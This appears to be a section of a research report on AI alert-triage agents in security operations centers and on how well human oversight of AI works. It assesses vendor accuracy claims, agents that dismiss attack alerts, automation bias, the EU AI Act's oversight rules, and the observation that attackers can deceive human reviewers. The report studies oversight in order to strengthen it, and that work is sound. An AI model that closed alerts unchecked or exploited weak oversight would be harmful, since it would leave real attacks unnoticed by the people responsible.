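Some commercial products close alerts without waiting for an analyst to review them. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, an expanded version of the agent in Bono's trial, marks alerts as false positives and resolves them, leaving the others open for an analyst. It records its reasons, and analysts can change its classifications, but they can use their corrections to teach it only for email alerts.

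The agent's handling of phishing reports is a finished product, while its handling of some cloud and identity alerts is in preview. The preview covers alerts about accounts compromised by password guessing and possible "reverse shells," which let an attacker type commands on a machine. Wrongly closing one of these alerts could do far more damage than missing one phishing email, and Bono's trial tested only emails.

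Microsoft says on its *Security Copilot* page that St. Luke's University Health Network saves nearly 200 hours a month because an agent handles thousands of false phishing alerts. The page doesn't include the number of real attacks the agent closed by mistake.

Bono reports that in Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples, the agent's precision and the share of malicious emails it found were both close to 80 percent. About 12 percent of the reported emails in Bono's collection were malicious. At those rates, the agent would close roughly 881 of every 1,000 reported emails, including about 24 real attacks. Analysts without the agent missed a similar share of attacks in the trial, so automatic closing wouldn't necessarily let more through. The agent may also have improved since 2025.

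At a security conference in 2026, Microsoft went beyond the trial's result by saying that the agent finds 6.5 times more malicious alerts than analysts working alone. The trial's figure was 6.5 times as many malicious emails found *per minute of analysts' time*, mostly because analysts no longer looked at emails the agent had judged harmless. When Bono assumed an agent with 80 percent precision that found 80 percent of malicious emails, the figure fell to about five, and the share of attacks found didn't improve.

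CrowdStrike says its triage software agrees with its expert analysts more than 98 percent of the time. In the running example, most alerts are false, so software that closed every alert would agree with a perfect analyst 91 percent of the time. A 2 percent disagreement would be about 22 alerts a day. If all of those were real attacks that the software closed, it would miss nearly a quarter of the 95 real attacks. CrowdStrike also trained the software on its analysts' past decisions, so the software may repeat mistakes that nobody caught, and those would count as agreement.

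Academic tests of triage agents show widely varying error rates. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested five common designs of language-model agent on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a staged attack, and gave each a SIEM to search. Every design wrongly dismissed at least 40 percent of the attack alerts. When their searches found no records, four of them dismissed at least 88 percent, as if an empty search proved that nothing had happened. Having an agent review its own decision usually increased errors. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong.

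The same researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third judges between them. The system requires stricter evidence to close an alert. It missed 3.1 percent of the attack alerts and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to analysts. However, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about failed web requests, and only two alerts concerned an attacker gaining higher privileges. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the system would catch the later, more dangerous stages of an attack.

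Customers can also get automatic alert closing without choosing it. According to Neowin's *Microsoft Defender XDR now automatically tunes low-severity alerts* (2026), Microsoft introduced 12 rules that automatically handle minor email alerts, including users' reports of junk or malware. UC Today's *Microsoft Rolls Out New Defender XDR Alert Tuning to Ease SOC Fatigue* (2026) adds that the rules took effect for every customer who hadn't opted out. Background checks reopen an alert if they find a threat that needs human attention. But a SOC that ignored the notice stopped seeing some alerts, even though no analyst had decided to trust the software.

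None of these vendors' figures comes from an independent audit of closed alerts. A customer could check a sample of those alerts, just as a SOC can with the ones its analysts dismiss. If 24 of every 881 closed emails were malicious, a random sample of 110 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one malicious email. An analyst working at the pace of Bono's control group could review the 110 emails in about four hours. The sample should also include emails that the agent flagged, so that the reviewer can't tell which ones the agent had closed.

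## What security operations centers show about human oversight of AI

Many rules about AI assume that an opaque system is safe if a trained person can reject its verdicts. Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found versions of this assumption in 41 policy documents, which rarely cited evidence for it. Security operations centers are a good place to test it because their analysts are specialists who have judged automated verdicts every day for years, and their mistakes can be expensive. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" component of responsible AI in that field.

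Experience in SOCs doesn't fully support the assumption. Analysts and their customers have overridden correct verdicts, as in the 3CX compromise, and accepted wrong ones, as in Microsoft's phishing trial. But they have also caught many errors, so the question is when oversight works.

### Measuring oversight

Most alerts in the running example are false, so an analyst who rejects every one is right 91 percent of the time but stops no attacks.

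The override rate is no better as a measure, because an analyst who rejected every verdict would score highest on it. Some regulators have relied on it anyway. Green describes guidance from the ICO and a European data protection body that treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often.

It is more useful to measure the share of the tool's correct verdicts that the analyst accepts and the share of its wrong verdicts that the analyst overrides. The table shows both measures for four imaginary analysts.

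| Analyst | Accuracy | Override rate | Correct verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every alert | 91% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Accepts every alert | 9% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Overrides 83% at random | 77% | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| Checks each alert carefully | 90% | 83% | 91% | 90% |

The careful analyst and the random one both override 909 alerts, but the careful one acts on 86 attacks, compared with 16 for the random one. The careful analyst is still slightly less accurate overall than the one who rejects every alert.

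If a person's overrides are unrelated to whether the verdicts are right, the two shares add up to 100 percent. A higher total means the person can tell right verdicts from wrong ones to some extent. The careful analyst's total is about 181 percent.

Researchers often use a stricter version, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) both describe. It counts only cases in which a person makes an initial decision and then receives advice that contradicts it:

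relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / (switches to correct advice + refusals of correct advice)

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice / (refusals of wrong advice + switches to wrong advice)

This version isolates the effect of the advice because it does not count correct answers the person would have reached alone. A SOC can rarely calculate it, because analysts usually see the verdict before they form a view.

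In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI system gave correct advice in 75 percent of trials. The published figures imply that participants accepted 72 percent of the correct advice and 61 percent of the wrong advice. They made the right choice 64 percent of the time, but would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had accepted everything. Adding explanations and separate advice for each type of input raised the share of right choices from 61.8 to 66.9 percent. This was because participants accepted more advice, both correct and wrong, not because they got better at spotting errors.

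Microsoft's phishing trial shows a similar pattern. Analysts who saw the agent's "malicious" verdicts accepted 88 percent of the correct ones and overrode 46 percent of the planted mistakes. The two rates add up to 134, the same total as for the control group, which judged the same kinds of email without seeing verdicts. For "harmless" verdicts, the total was 140 with the verdicts and 148 without them, a difference that could easily be chance because each analyst saw only one planted mistake of each kind. Seeing the verdicts made analysts agree with the agent more often, but there is no sign that it helped them tell its mistakes from its correct answers.

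To calculate either share, someone has to establish independently which verdicts were right, and nobody did this for the Companion's tickets in the university SOC. Even the count of overrides is ambiguous. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* reports that analysts deleted the Companion's recommended action from 34 reports, but in two cases they did so because someone had already taken the action.

### Conditions for effective oversight

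Evidence from SOCs and related experiments suggests five conditions for effective oversight. No study has tested all five together, and some have much better support than others.

Giving analysts separate evidence for checking a verdict has the strongest support. Manzey's participants largely stopped ignoring alarms once they could open an image that showed whether an alarm was right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also reports that combining independent human and AI judgments improves accuracy. This is a reason to record an analyst's judgment before showing the verdict, and Green cites experiments in which a similar step helped. But Dzindolet's participants, who answered before seeing the aid's answer, still preferred their own decisions when the aid was far more accurate. A SOC that collects both judgments may therefore need a fixed rule for combining them, such as sending disagreements to a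 second analyst.

Analysts also need enough time. This follows mostly from arithmetic, since NCSA had more alerts than its analysts could read. Manzey's fourth experiment, which added an extra task, also supports it. But no study described here compared SOCs that differed only in staffing, so the evidence does not show how much time is enough.

The evidence that analysts need authority to act comes from a few cases, such as Capita's delay and CISA's simulated attacks. The two organizations CISA tested probably differed in many ways besides their analysts' authority. Still, an analyst's correct decision does little good if nobody can carry it out.

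There is a strong argument for giving analysts feedback on outcomes, since those who never learn the truth about dismissed alerts can't correct a low opinion of a tool. But there is little direct evidence, and no study described here gave outcomes to one group of analysts and withheld them from another. Analysts can also make later feedback harder to use. Before filing reports on 26 tickets in the university SOC, they deleted the Companion's statement that it was uncertain, so a reviewer who saw only the report could not tell which cases had been doubtful.

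The idea that analysts should face no penalty for a reasoned override has the weakest support, since it rests on an analysis of incentives and a few interviews. Some government agencies instead require written justification and a supervisor's approval for any override. Green thinks researchers should evaluate this practice. It may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes disagreeing with the system more work than agreeing. A SOC could avoid that imbalance by asking for a short reason whether the analyst agrees or disagrees.

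Most of these conditions depend on managers rather than on screen design. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise calls oversight an organizational design problem "before it is an interface one." *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), though mainly about interfaces, also identifies the design of the overseer's work as a neglected part of the problem.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

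The EU AI Act sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, which include some tools for hiring staff and some safety components of critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
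- remain aware of automation bias, which the law names explicitly
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Article 26 concerns the organization that uses the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarizes it as a duty to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority.

The Act therefore covers authority, one of the five conditions. Article 14 does not mention time, feedback or penalties for overriding. It requires separate checking only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control.

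*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that Article 14 may protect people better than the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A person can be involved in every decision and still have no effect, whereas Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. The paper also notes that a threshold for "effective" is hard to set when nobody knows the right answer. The two shares could provide a threshold wherever experts can later establish which outputs were correct.

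Awareness of automation bias is probably a weak safeguard against it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* describes a trial in which 40 clinicians checked scans for a torn knee ligament. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. SOCs illustrate this problem, because the analyst's employer, not the vendor, sets the staffing levels and ticket targets.

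Testing whether overseers understand a system is also difficult. Moosmann's analysts often made correct decisions that they could not justify, so a test that requires explanations could fail people who make good decisions.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2, 2027 as the start date for the Act's listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, attributes these dates to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight bodies.

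### Whether the Act covers SOC tools

Most SOC tools probably fall outside the high-risk category, even when they protect a power grid. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) state that a system used solely for cybersecurity, such as one that helps detect unauthorized access, is not a safety component of critical infrastructure. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists an out-of-scope tool that closely resembles the products in many SOCs. The tool monitors an electricity grid's network traffic, detects anomalies and alerts security staff.

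The guidelines are a draft and would not be binding even in final form. But the law firm Jones Day expects them to become a benchmark for the authorities that enforce the Act, according to its summary, *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026).

Some security products could still qualify by another route, because the Act also lists systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior, and many security products give each user a risk score. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives no example from security, but it excludes a courier company's software that tracks parcels and tells the responsible employee when one goes off its route, because any monitoring of workers is incidental. An alert that someone is using a stolen password is similar to the parcel software. A product that ranks employees by how likely they are to steal data is harder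 to exclude, since its purpose is to judge their behavior.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green argues that most evidence shows people can't reliably oversee algorithms. They tend to override good advice and follow bad advice, and explanations can increase their trust in wrong recommendations. In several US jurisdictions, judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, which has inflated detention rates.

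Green also argues that ineffective oversight does harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can praise the algorithm when things go well and blame the person using it when they go badly. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though the chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

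Green would still keep people involved, but would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing. Agencies would have to show through experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, that people can oversee the algorithm. The public would review the justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

The phishing trial supports Green's doubts about overseers, but Green also cites a study of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. SOC analysts sometimes do the same when they have local knowledge that their tools lack.

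One of Green's reasons for pessimism is that judging a prediction is harder than making one. That may be true of a score that predicts a defendant's behavior, which nobody can check at the time. But a security verdict usually concerns something that has already happened and left records, so an analyst with good logs may find it easier to check the verdict than to notice the event unaided.

A tool with a high error rate can also still be fit for use if checks are quick and nobody suffers while they are done. A wrong facial recognition match is much more dangerous if police arrest someone before checking it properly. Green would reply that some uses, including police facial recognition, are unjust however accurate the system or careful the check. Evidence from SOCs can't settle whether those uses are unjust.

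The evidence on blame is mixed. Green thinks responsibility belongs with organizations, and the ICO did hold Interserve and Capita responsible. But most practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* wanted humans to verify language models, which would create the false sense of security that Green describes if a SOC had too few people to do it.

These findings do not show that SOCs should remove the analyst. Ndichu and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work. Green's demand that tools be tested before adoption is easier to meet in a SOC. Before buying a product, a SOC could plant wrong verdicts among real ones, as Microsoft did, and measure how many its own analysts catch.

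### Drug-safety alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have measured overrides more thoroughly than SOCs have. Prescribing software warns physicians when a drug may conflict with a patient's allergies, other medicines or kidney function, and physicians can usually override the warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues reviewed 23 studies in which physicians overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 percent of alerts (*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, 2020).

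In many of these studies, pharmacists or physicians later used patients' charts and published guidelines to judge whether the overrides were appropriate. They approved between 29.4 and 100 percent of the overrides, and the rate varied greatly by type of alert. Reviewers approved at least 63 percent of allergy alert overrides in every study that reported a figure, but between none and 95 percent of drug interaction alert overrides. All five studies that examined harm found more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides.

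Hospital records also show that override rates can be misleading. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92 percent of 7,098 interaction alerts. But in about 60 percent of the recorded overrides, physicians said they would follow the alert's advice, either by monitoring as recommended (33 percent) or by adjusting the dose as recommended (27 percent). The study does not show how many followed through.

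The reviews allow a rough estimate of the share of correct alerts that physicians accept. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 interaction alerts in US primary care practices, of which physicians accepted 40 percent, or about 9,900. Reviewers judged 496 overrides and found 68 percent appropriate. If the other overrides were similar, physicians wrongly overrode about 4,700 alerts. Even if every accepted alert was correct, they accepted at most 68 percent of the correct ones. The estimate is rough because the reviewers chose overrides only from the 62 physicians and other prescribers who overrode most often.

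These alerts typically concern a named drug and a known risk, so high override rates can occur without an opaque model. Poly and colleagues blame alerts that are irrelevant, repetitive, or unclear about why they appeared.

### How far the lesson travels

Hospitals and SOCs differ in ways that affect how well people can oversee a system.

| | SOCs | Hospital drug alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Attackers try to look harmless | Drug interactions do not adapt |
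| Frequency of real cases | About 0.01% of NCSA's alerts came from successful attacks | Reviewers found 32% of the sampled primary care overrides inappropriate |
| Volume | About 13,800 alerts a day for nine people at NCSA | About 19 interaction alerts a day for inpatients at the Saudi hospital |
| Outcomes | A missed attack may stay hidden for months | The patient's chart often shows what happened next |
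| Decision-maker | Usually had no part in the event | Chose the drug that the alert questions |

An attacker can deceive the human reviewer as well as the software. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* cites a study in which expert reviewers rated deceptive threat reports as genuine as often as they did authentic ones. Only ten people took part, but the result suggests that a person who catches a system's accidental errors may still miss deliberate deception. Human oversight may therefore work better in fields where nobody is trying to deceive the reviewers.

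Oversight should also be easier when alerts are fewer and real cases are more common, because reviewers have time to check each alert and can learn what real cases look like. Physicians' poor record with some alerts shows that these advantages are not enough. Physicians may be more reluctant than analysts to accept a warning because it concerns their own decision.

Missing outcomes are also a problem in hiring, which the Act treats as high-risk. A recruiter who rejects a candidate because of a low score never learns how that person would have performed, just as an analyst may never learn about an attack behind a closed alert. The Commission's *Employment* page describes a background-check tool whose output heavily influences which candidates advance, even though people formally review it. Recruiters could test their reliance on such a tool by interviewing a random sample of the candidates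 it scored poorly, without telling the interviewers the scores.

The findings from SOCs are limited because they come from few organizations and many concern closed signature products. SOC analysts also often have a separate record of the event, which overseers elsewhere may lack. An official who sees only an applicant's file and a score calculated from that file has much less to check the score against.
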